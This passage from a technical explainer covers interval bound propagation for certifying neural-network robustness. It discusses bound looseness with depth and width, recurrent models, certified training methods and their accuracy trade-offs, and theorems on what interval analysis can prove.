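Each layer multiplies the IBP radius by this factor, so k layers multiply it by the factor's k-th power. The optimal box grows by the factor only once, regardless of depth, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

With n = 100, the factor is about 8. After five layers, the optimal box has about 8 times its original radius, while the IBP box has about 32,300 times. The IBP box's radius is roughly 4,050 times the optimal box's, entirely because IBP computes five boxes instead of one.

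Many networks start training from independent Gaussian weights instead. For two linear layers with such weights and n hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues prove that the average optimal radius divided by the average IBP radius is

√π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large n this is close to √(π/(2n)).

| Hidden neurons | Tightness of two random linear layers |
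| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |

The square root comes from cancellation. The optimal box adds n path products with random signs, which partly cancel, so the sum typically grows like √n. IBP adds their absolute values, so its sum grows like n. At width 500, the IBP radius is about 18 times too large after two layers. Random orthogonal layers of the same width give the same figure, so the result isn't specific to one way of choosing weights.

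Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of a deeper network with L layers is at most the two-layer value at the narrowest hidden width, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). Six layers of width 500 therefore have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018. This limit is loose because it counts the loss at only one join in each pair of layers. Counting paths through the whole network suggests that each additional layer reduces tightness by another factor of about 18, as with orthogonal matrices. The optimal radius for the six-layer network would then be less than a millionth of the IBP radius.

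ReLUs slightly reduce the effect of width. At random initialization, about half of the hidden neurons are inactive, so half of the paths disappear and the network behaves as if it were half as wide. For two layers, Mao and colleagues show that this raises local tightness by a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows. In simulations on MNIST, they measured factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a predicted 1.414. At width 500, tightness rises from 0.056 to about 0.079, so the bounds are still very loose.

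The theory assumes independent weights, whereas a convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image. Mao and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in this field, using CIFAR-10 images. Before training, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted, with and without ReLUs. All of these rates describe untrained networks, and training can change tightness greatly.

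### Why rescaling the weights does not help

Smaller weights make the intervals narrower. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that, in an untrained ReLU network, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight.

The division by two comes from the ReLU, which halves the interval width on average when the weights are symmetric around zero. Under that symmetry, an interval [l, u] is as likely as its mirror image [−u, −l]. The two intervals have a total width of 2(u − l), and the ReLU keeps only the parts above zero, which have a total width of u − l.

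Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose random starting weights, the average interval width grows by a factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. One layer in the experiments of Shi and colleagues had 32,768 inputs per neuron, which gives a factor of about 45. They proposed Gaussian weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n instead, which keep the average width constant from layer to layer and make training with interval bounds more stable.

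Multiplying W₁ by a positive constant c multiplies both |W₂W₁| and |W₂||W₁| by c, so their ratio stays the same and the bounds become no more accurate relative to the true ranges. Mao and colleagues likewise point out that tightness at initialisation does not depend on the variance of the weights.

In a plain ReLU network without biases or normalisation, weights that keep the interval width constant also multiply the typical size of the neurons' values by √(π/n) per layer. For n = 500 this factor is 0.079, the same as the tightness of two ReLU layers at that width. The intervals stay equally wide, while the logit differences they must resolve become about 13 times smaller with each layer. Similarly, halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves every margin along with its IBP bound, so a negative bound stays negative.

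### Depth in time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Its effective depth grows with the length of the sequence, so it is a hard test for interval bounds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked under what conditions IBP remains useful no matter how long the sequence gets.

One of their examples has a state of two numbers that starts at zero. At each step, the network multiplies the state by the matrix

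0.6 × [1, 1; −1, 1]

and adds an input xₜ from [−ε, ε], multiplied by 0.5, to both numbers. (The semicolon separates the rows.) The matrix rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it to about 85% of its length. Old inputs fade away, so the state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero.

IBP replaces the −1 in the matrix by 1. Each row of absolute values then sums to 1.2, so the radius grows by 20% per step, plus 0.5ε for the new input. After t steps the IBP radius is

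2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

The interval bound diverges even though the network is contracting. It passes the true limit of 4.7ε at the sixth step and reaches about 93ε after 20 steps and about 22,700ε after 50.

The outcome is different if each number in the state has its own update,

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

with a factor aₜ between 0 and 1. Mamba, a sequence model used as an alternative to transformers, works this way. An earlier input can reach a later value of h along only one path within the recurrence, and every factor on that path is non-negative. For instance, if a is always 0.9 and each u has radius 0.1ε, both the IBP radius and the true radius rise towards ε and never exceed it. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes are exact over time for such updates, given the intervals for aₜ and uₜ.

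That last condition matters because the network computes aₜ and uₜ from its input with ordinary layers, where signs do mix. To measure how loose the bounds are across the whole network, Xie and Alanwar divided the margin lost under IBP by the margin that a small perturbation would remove given the network's true sensitivity. A ratio of 1 would mean exact bounds. On small models trained in the ordinary way to classify film reviews, typical ratios ranged from about 500 to 178,000. The recurrence did not make the bounds progressively looser, since the median ratio changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 when the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

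Some related models multiply the state by complex numbers, which rotate it. In two such trained models, the same measure reached about 5 × 10⁶⁵ on the reviews alone. With 1,024 tokens of text in front, the bounds on almost every review exceeded the largest number the computer could represent. Xie and Alanwar then replaced each two-dimensional box with a disk, which keeps its shape when it rotates, and the measure stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. This comparison isolates the cause well because only the shape used for the bounds changed, while the weights and reviews stayed the same.

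LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network, use gates to control what the state retains. Xie and Alanwar constructed a two-neuron LSTM whose true range shrinks to zero as ε does. Its IBP box still settles at a width of at least 0.94 for every positive ε, and a smaller ε only makes it take longer to reach that width. The excess width comes from positive and negative weights in the recurrent matrix, not from the gates, which are constant in this example. In trained LSTMs and GRUs, small differences in the state typically died out, while the interval calculation magnified them roughly 1.2 to 2.3 times per token. When Xie and Alanwar perturbed a single token 128 or more positions before the end, IBP could not certify any perturbation, however small.

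The sign rule also extends beyond linear layers and ReLUs when perturbations are small. Xie and Alanwar show that as ε shrinks, IBP's margin loss per unit of ε approaches the sum of the absolute effects along all paths, whereas the true loss depends on their signed sum for each input. Similarly, in Neumaier's one-variable example, 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), the two terms have slopes of 1 and −1/4 near x = 0. On [−r, r] with small r, the true radius of the output is about 0.75r, but interval arithmetic adds the sizes of the slopes and gets about 1.25r.

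Depth therefore loosens interval bounds only where paths of opposite sign meet. A ReLU network with a hundred layers of non-negative weights may have very wide output intervals, but they are exact because the true outputs vary just as widely. With two random linear layers of width 500, where such paths do meet, the IBP radius is already 18 times the true radius.

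## Training networks so that their intervals stay narrow

The width of an IBP interval depends on the network's weights, so training can penalise wide intervals as well as wrong answers. A network trained this way can have nearly exact intervals, while an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture has intervals too wide to be useful.

### The loss function

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is

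log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the margin against rival class j and the sum runs over all rivals. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large and positive, and it grows as the margins shrink or turn negative.

Training for robustness should use the smallest margins in the perturbation box, but computing them exactly takes too long. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and uses the margins at the input the attack finds. Another input in the box may have a higher loss, so this gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. IBP training uses worst-case logits, which combine the lower bound on the correct class's logit with the upper bounds on the other logits. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

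In the toy network of the first section, the clean margin is 1.3, the smallest margin in the box is 0.7, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.4. The corresponding losses are 0.24, 0.40 and 0.51. An IBP loss below log 2 (about 0.69) amounts to an interval certificate, because the loss can be that low only if every margin bound is positive.

The bounds are computed with matrix multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so backpropagation can compute gradients through them as it does for ordinary outputs. Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with these bounds in 3.5 seconds per pass through the MNIST training set, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method with tighter bounds.

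Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

κ × (loss on the clean logits) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case logits).

They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. Raising ε gradually turned out to be necessary, probably because an untrained network's worst-case logits at full ε consist almost entirely of excess width and carry little information about the images. The target can also be larger than the ε used for testing. For MNIST tested at ε = 0.1, the best network was trained at ε = 0.2.

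### How training removes conflicting paths

In a linear network, IBP's lower bound on a margin is the clean margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the path products. Every path therefore lowers the bound, including paths that cancel each other out and contribute nothing to the output.

In the example from the previous section, h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the output is h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. The two paths from x₂ cancel, but they account for half of the IBP radius of 4ε. If gradient descent shrinks both weights on x₂ by the same amount, the output remains 2x₁ and the clean loss doesn't change, while the IBP radius falls. Once both weights reach zero, the radius is 2ε, which is exact. The paths from x₁ also add to the radius, but shrinking their weights changes the output, so the clean loss can counteract it.

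Mao and colleagues give a Lean-checked proof of a more general result for deep linear networks. They subtract the gradient of the ordinary loss from the gradient of the IBP loss, which isolates what the intervals add to training. To first order, a small step that reduces this added part of the loss raises tightness or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output, input values must lie between −1 and 1, and a small change to the weights must alter the optimal radii by a much smaller percentage than the IBP radii. For example, if an input box of radius 1 has true output radii of at most 1, a fifth of the IBP percentage or less is small enough. Real networks don't have uniform tightness, and the ordinary part of the loss could still reduce tightness, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its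 size.

### The same method on different networks

Gowal and colleagues measured how many robust images IBP fails to certify on networks trained with it. They computed one upper bound on the error rate with IBP alone, counting every image it could not certify as an error, and another with a mixed-integer programming solver, which is exact if it finishes in time. SVHN, in the last row, is a dataset of house-number photographs.

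| Test images and ε | Error bound from IBP | Error bound from the solver | Images IBP proves per 100 the solver proves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 99.3 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 99.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 98.5 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 97.2 |

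Gowal and colleagues also counted an image as an error if it remained unresolved after ten minutes of solving and a weaker fallback method. The true error rates may therefore be slightly lower, and the number of robust images that IBP fails to verify may be slightly higher than the table indicates.

In the published results for MNIST at ε = 0.1, such a network mislabels 1.06% of the 10,000 test images. It labels another 186 correctly, but their output intervals overlap, so IBP does not prove them robust. PGD finds an attack on 105 of these 186, more than half, and the solver proves 69 robust. For the remaining 12, the solver either finds an attack that PGD missed or fails to settle the question.

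Tightness also varies greatly with how a network is trained. Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different methods. At ε = 2/255, the PGD-trained network had a tightness of 0.001, so its IBP intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. The IBP-trained network had a tightness of 0.803, so its intervals were only about 25% too wide. These local values leave out the effect of unstable ReLUs.

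*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a similar result with a stronger verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an adversarially trained seven-layer network withstood AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, on 72.4% of the test images. But a complete verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. A second network with the same architecture, trained partly on IBP bounds, withstood the attacks on 68.4% of the images and had a certified accuracy of 65.1%. Ten images are a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling alone.

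Robust networks can be very hard to verify, and the looseness of a bound depends as much on the network as on the method. However, training a network with one method's bounds doesn't necessarily make it easier to verify with other methods. Gowal and colleagues used a solver for their comparisons because earlier work had found that certified training often works well only with the verifier it was designed for.

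### The cost in accuracy

Near-exact intervals restrict what a network can compute, as the sign conditions in the previous section show for linear layers. The networks of Mao and colleagues show this drawback in practice. Their comparison also includes COLT, a certified method that uses no IBP bounds in training; IBP-R, which uses them only as a weak penalty; and SABR, which computes them on smaller boxes.

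| Training on CIFAR-10 | ε | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
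| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At each perturbation size ε, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. It is 18 percentage points lower with IBP training than with PGD training at ε = 2/255, and 27 points lower at ε = 8/255.

Certified accuracy follows a different pattern. At 2/255, IBP-R does best with a tightness of only 0.033, because a complete verifier does the final check and can cope with intervals that are far too wide for IBP. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact intervals come out ahead. Mao and colleagues saw the same change with a smaller network and many values of ε. Up to about ε = 0.005, IBP training reduced even certified accuracy compared with PGD training, and from about ε = 0.01 it increased it. (For comparison, 2/255 is about 0.008.)

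On larger problems, training for narrow intervals can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, they used IBP to prove an error rate of at most 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The network mislabelled 84.04% of the unaltered images, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

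### Depth and width after training

Mao and colleagues also trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images, which indicates how well a network can fit the data while keeping its intervals narrow. Accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then fell, even though deeper networks should fit better. Tightness fell up to 7 layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues conclude that in the deepest networks, the pressure to keep intervals narrow outweighs the benefit of extra layers.

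Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept improving its accuracy, though by less each time, while its interval bounds gradually loosened. This fits the pattern in untrained networks, where adding depth loosens the bounds faster than adding width does.

Narrow layers are a particular problem for interval bounds. If the data have many coordinates but vary along only k directions, a linear network can compress each input to k numbers and then restore it perfectly. Mao and colleagues show that if these directions are random, the box around the input still grows. For k = 100, its radius grows about 64-fold under IBP and about 8-fold even in the optimal box. A layer as wide as the input could pass it on unchanged, and the box would not grow.

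Widening a network improves certified accuracy on test images only slightly. Mao and colleagues compared standard networks with ones two or four times as wide, across several datasets and training methods. In ten of eleven comparisons, the widest network had higher certified accuracy than the standard one, by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. The exception was plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

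Training narrows only the intervals that enter the loss, which matters for networks that read long texts. Xie and Alanwar found that a loss computed from training texts is almost unaffected by the parts of Mamba's state that take longer to fade than those texts last. The certificates can then fail when a long context precedes the text. They therefore added to the loss a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a given context. On one task, small models related to Mamba kept nearly as many certificates with the context as without it, at a clean accuracy above 80%. With Mamba itself, clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

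### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

The training loss can underestimate the worst case, as long as a sound verifier checks the whole perturbation box afterwards. Several methods train with such a loss to recover accuracy.

SABR, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, runs PGD to find an adversarial input, then computes the IBP loss only on a smaller box around that input, inside the perturbation box. The smaller box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, so SABR becomes IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. The smaller box leaves out most of the perturbation box, but it covers a region where the network is likely to fail, and its intervals accumulate much less excess width.

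Mao and colleagues found that a trained network's tightness depends mainly on λε, the size of the propagated box, and much less on ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, lowering λ improved both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. Plain IBP training had therefore made the intervals narrower than a strong verifier needed.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes two losses,

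α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (PGD loss).

In the toy network, with α = 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.40, or about 0.41. The true worst-case loss always lies between the PGD loss and the IBP loss, and α determines where in that range the training loss falls.

AD-CERT, a newer method introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the PGD loss with a comparison between two networks. It first trains a "teacher" with adversarial training, then trains a "student" with the same architecture to give the answers on attacked images that the teacher gives on clean ones. An IBP loss keeps the student's intervals narrow during this training. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy kept rising as the weight of the IBP loss decreased, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

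These gains depend on stronger verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published SABR configuration for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked it with CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier that is usually tighter than IBP. They measured a certified accuracy of 46.3%, whereas the original publication reported 62.8% with a complete verifier. At 8/255 the corresponding figures are 34.5% and 35.1%, so complete verification adds little there, which is consistent with the high tightness of SABR networks at that radius.

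### Why tighter bounds can train worse

IBP is one of the loosest methods in use, so we would expect a tighter method to give better training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five bounding methods, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the method used to train it. They measured how tight each method was separately, by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of ε.

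| Bounding method | How it bounds the network | Precision score | Certified after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | a constant range for each neuron | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | as IBP at unstable ReLUs, exact elsewhere | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | linear functions of the input | 3.36 | 70.2% |

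IBP had the lowest precision but the best result. It was also best in four of five other combinations of dataset and network. CROWN-IBP was best in the fifth, by 0.7 percentage points.

The result is puzzling because hBox never gives looser bounds than IBP, so it can certify a network on every image where IBP can. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP, as Jovanović and colleagues prove for any such pair of methods. Gradient descent must be failing to find that hBox network. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that can make the search harder: jumps and high sensitivity to the weights.

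A network with one weight, w, shows how a jump in the bound arises. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and IBP returns exactly this. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, either 0 or x + w, whichever fits better overall. When w is at most 0, it uses 0 and returns 1. As soon as w is positive, it uses x + w, and the bound drops from 1 to w.

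At w = 0.01, CROWN's lower bound is therefore 0.01 instead of 1. Lowering w to zero would restore the bound, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. It reflects only the slope to the right of it, where the bound rises with w, so gradient descent would increase w.

The hBox bound jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. For example, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) is always zero, but while the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats the two terms as independent, and its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, the terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. The IBP bound stays at −2, which is looser, but it doesn't jump.

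Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If you vary the first layer's weights along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. CROWN and DeepZ divide by quantities that depend on the weights, and each layer compounds these fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives ratios of polynomials of degree at most 60,000. The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

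The most direct evidence that jumps in the loss can hurt training comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP's bounds. They first widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous, and certified 80.0% of the MNIST images. In a second version, the widening never exceeded that amount but jumped as the bounds changed. Certified accuracy fell to 57.0% when the jumps were most frequent, even though the bounds were tighter. With few jumps it was 81.8%, slightly above the continuous version, so some jumps can be worth accepting for tighter bounds.

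If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help the tighter methods. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They prove that this removes jumps in the loss and makes its local minima less sharp. They estimate the average from samples because it can't be computed exactly for a real network.

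| Bounds used in training | Certified accuracy with ordinary gradients | With smoothed gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly, mathematically identical to CROWN | 90.04% | 91.88% |

Smoothing reversed the order, and tighter bounds gave better networks. This supports the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues, although the best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above IBP with ordinary gradients. The amount of smoothing also matters. On one small network, Balauca and colleagues found that random changes of size 10⁻⁶ left a harmful local minimum in place, changes of 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and changes of 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

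The paradox is also weaker at small ε. Gowal and colleagues found that a method with tighter bounds beat IBP only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In that setting, with the tuning of Kaulen and colleagues, a version of CROWN-IBP that can shift gradually to plain IBP bounds during training reaches a certified accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP, and also has higher clean accuracy. The best settings at 2/255 keep more weight on the tighter bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 switch almost entirely to IBP.

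### Accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually publish one network per method, but every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole range. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's trade-off front, the set of networks that no other setting they found could improve on in one kind of accuracy without doing worse in the other. They tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark and checked the best networks with a complete verifier.

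On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the joint Pareto front of all methods consists only of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR tends to have higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. Plain IBP is about nine points behind on both measures. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all have networks on the front, and the differences between them are small. One plain IBP network has 51.0% clean accuracy and 35.4% certified accuracy, while an MTL-IBP network has 54.2% and 35.3%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuned IBP matches the best methods.

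Certified accuracy has therefore improved mostly at small ε. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of up to 50.0% at 2/255 and 32.0% at 8/255 for their IBP networks. AD-CERT now reaches 65.1% and 35.8%, gains of about 15 and 4 points in eight years. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.4% at 8/255. ReLU networks and the way IBP trains them may therefore be part of what limits certified accuracy at that radius.

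Small differences between recent methods are weak evidence that one is better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that AD-CERT improves on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network tuned by Kaulen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 30.7%, compared with 27.7% for the same method in an earlier benchmark and 28.2% for AD-CERT. CC-DIST, an earlier teacher-and-student method by De Palma, has a published certified accuracy of 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only 59.8% when the AD-CERT team retrained it with their own teacher and settings.

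Most of these figures probably overestimate accuracy on new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments so that their results would be comparable. They then repeated the search for CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a fifth of the training images instead. Every method's front was then worse than before, throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255.

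## Limits on what intervals can prove for any network

Current methods of training networks for narrow intervals reduce accuracy. The cause may be the methods themselves, or there may be functions that no network can compute with tight interval bounds. One theorem shows that every continuous function can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are nearly exact. Another, which seems at first to conflict with it, shows that even for just three points, interval analysis cannot prove that any ReLU network has every robustness property an ideal classifier would have.

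### Networks with nearly exact intervals

The same function can have loose interval bounds in one network and exact bounds in another. Take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On the input interval [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. IBP returns [−1, 2] for the sum because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. It returns the exact range for the nested version. The inner ReLU outputs [0, 2], the subtraction gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU sets negative values to zero, giving [0, 1].

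The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network comes as close as you like to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. It doesn't distinguish the nested version from the other network, since both compute the function exactly. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a stronger theorem that also covers intervals. For every such function f and every error δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose IBP interval, on every box in the set, has its lower end within δ of the true minimum of f on that box and its upper end within δ of the true maximum.

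Their construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and gives each slice its own subnetwork. A slice contributes its full height where f lies above it and nothing where f lies below it. An outer ReLU clips each subnetwork's output, as in the nested example, so its interval never extends beyond the slice. Each slice therefore adds at most δ/2 of error, however loose the bounds inside its subnetwork become.

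These errors don't accumulate, because IBP is exact on most slices. If a slice lies well below the minimum of f on the box, IBP returns exactly its full height, and if it lies well above the maximum, IBP returns zero. A slice well between the two contributes nothing at some inputs and its full height at others, so its true interval is the widest possible one. Only two slices near each end can cause errors, and those errors add up to δ.

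The subnetwork for a slice adds up "bumps", one for every rectangle of a fine grid where f lies above the slice. Each bump equals 1 on its rectangle and drops to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. If the input box fits in one of these rectangles, that rectangle's bump contributes exactly 1. Overlapping bumps add an uncertain but non-negative amount, so clipping the sum at 1 removes the uncertainty.

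In one of their examples, a network approximates f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] using five slices of height 0.8, so δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], the range of f is [−2, 2], and IBP on the network returns [−2, 1.2]. This interval misses some values of f but contains every output of the network, which only approximates f.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if a complete verifier gives good results on a trained network, there is another network that is just as accurate and gets equally good verification results with IBP alone. If training doesn't find that network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

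### The cost of constructing them

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use. The proof needs a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides, or one that can be used to build such a function. Sigmoid and tanh qualify directly, and ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1. Multiplying the input by a large number turns any such function into a near-vertical step, and steps can be combined into bumps.

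They also reduced the number of ReLUs in a bump with m inputs from 10m − 3 to 4m + 2, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a drop from 30,717 to 12,290. But the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two points per coordinate has 2^3072 points, more than 10^924.

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can convert every network into one with nearly exact intervals. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and you want to find both ends of its output range to within δ. If δ is at least 1/2, the answer [0.5, 0.5] is always good enough. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for any smaller δ, so even a rough estimate is hard to compute. They translate a logical formula into a network whose maximum exceeds 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and is at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. If you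 could quickly convert that network into one with nearly exact intervals, one IBP pass would show whether the formula can be satisfied.

This is a worst-case result about networks that encode logic puzzles. It doesn't settle how hard the conversion is for an image classifier.

### Three points that no network fully certifies

Mirman and colleagues found a limit on interval certification that more computation cannot overcome. Their example has three inputs, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −, + and −, and the sign of the network's single output is the predicted label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier such as 1 − |x| can be robust at every radius below 1. They proved that no ReLU network, of any depth or shape, can have interval certificates for all three points at every radius below 1.

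The proof assumes that such a network f exists and derives a contradiction. Every input strictly between −1 and 1 lies in some certified box around 0, so f is positive there. Likewise, f is negative between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. Because f is continuous, it must equal zero at −1 and at 1.

The next step uses a general theorem about non-invertible points, which are different inputs with the same output. If a ReLU network outputs v at several inputs, the smallest box containing those inputs has a smaller box strictly inside it whose IBP interval contains v. Here v is 0 and the inputs are −1 and 1, so some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has an IBP output containing 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is below 1. The box [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], and enlarging an input box never shrinks its IBP interval, so the IBP interval for [−ε, ε] also contains 0. IBP therefore can't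 certify the point 0 at radius ε, which contradicts the assumption.

The function 1 − |x| shows where the smaller box comes from. As a network, it is

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The two ReLUs have the values (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1, and the output is zero at both points. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), also gives zero. No input produces this combination, but IBP allows it on [−0.5, 0.5] because each ReLU can reach 0.5 separately there. The network is robust at 0 for every radius below 1, but IBP certifies it only for radii below 0.5. The full proof goes through a network one operation at a time and shows that IBP always allows some such combination at a radius where the network is still robust.

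Mirman and colleagues illustrate the loss of precision with the network described earlier, whose IBP interval is [−1, 1] for each of the input ranges [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The true hidden values form lines, which IBP encloses in rectangles. After the second affine layer, the rectangles for different input ranges overlap, although the lines do not. Because the three ranges have radius exactly 1 and share the endpoints −1 and 1, even exact output intervals would touch zero. The theorem is stronger because it shows that the failure occurs at some radius below 1.

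Two points on a line don't cause this problem. With −1 labelled − and 1 labelled +, the network f(x) = x has exact intervals and certifies both points at every radius below 1. When three points have alternating labels, the middle one forces the function to rise and then fall, which creates the non-invertible points.

### One radius or all of them

The two theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a small error and the three-point theorem allows none. On the box [−ε, ε], the minimum of 1 − |x| is 1 − ε. If δ is smaller than that, the near-exact network has a positive lower bound and IBP certifies the point. At ε = 0.9, δ = 0.05 is small enough. But as ε approaches 1, the minimum shrinks to zero, so no single δ > 0 works for every radius.

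A small network with two hidden layers makes this concrete. Let

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5 ReLU(x − 0.9)) and f(x) = 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x).

The function s is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. The output f is therefore 1 around the point 0 and −1 around the outer points, with steep ramps that cross zero at x = −1 and x = 1. IBP certifies the outer points at every radius below 1 and the middle point at every radius below 0.95. If the ramps are ten times as steep, the limit for the middle point rises to 0.995. Each further increase requires steeper ramps, and the limit can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

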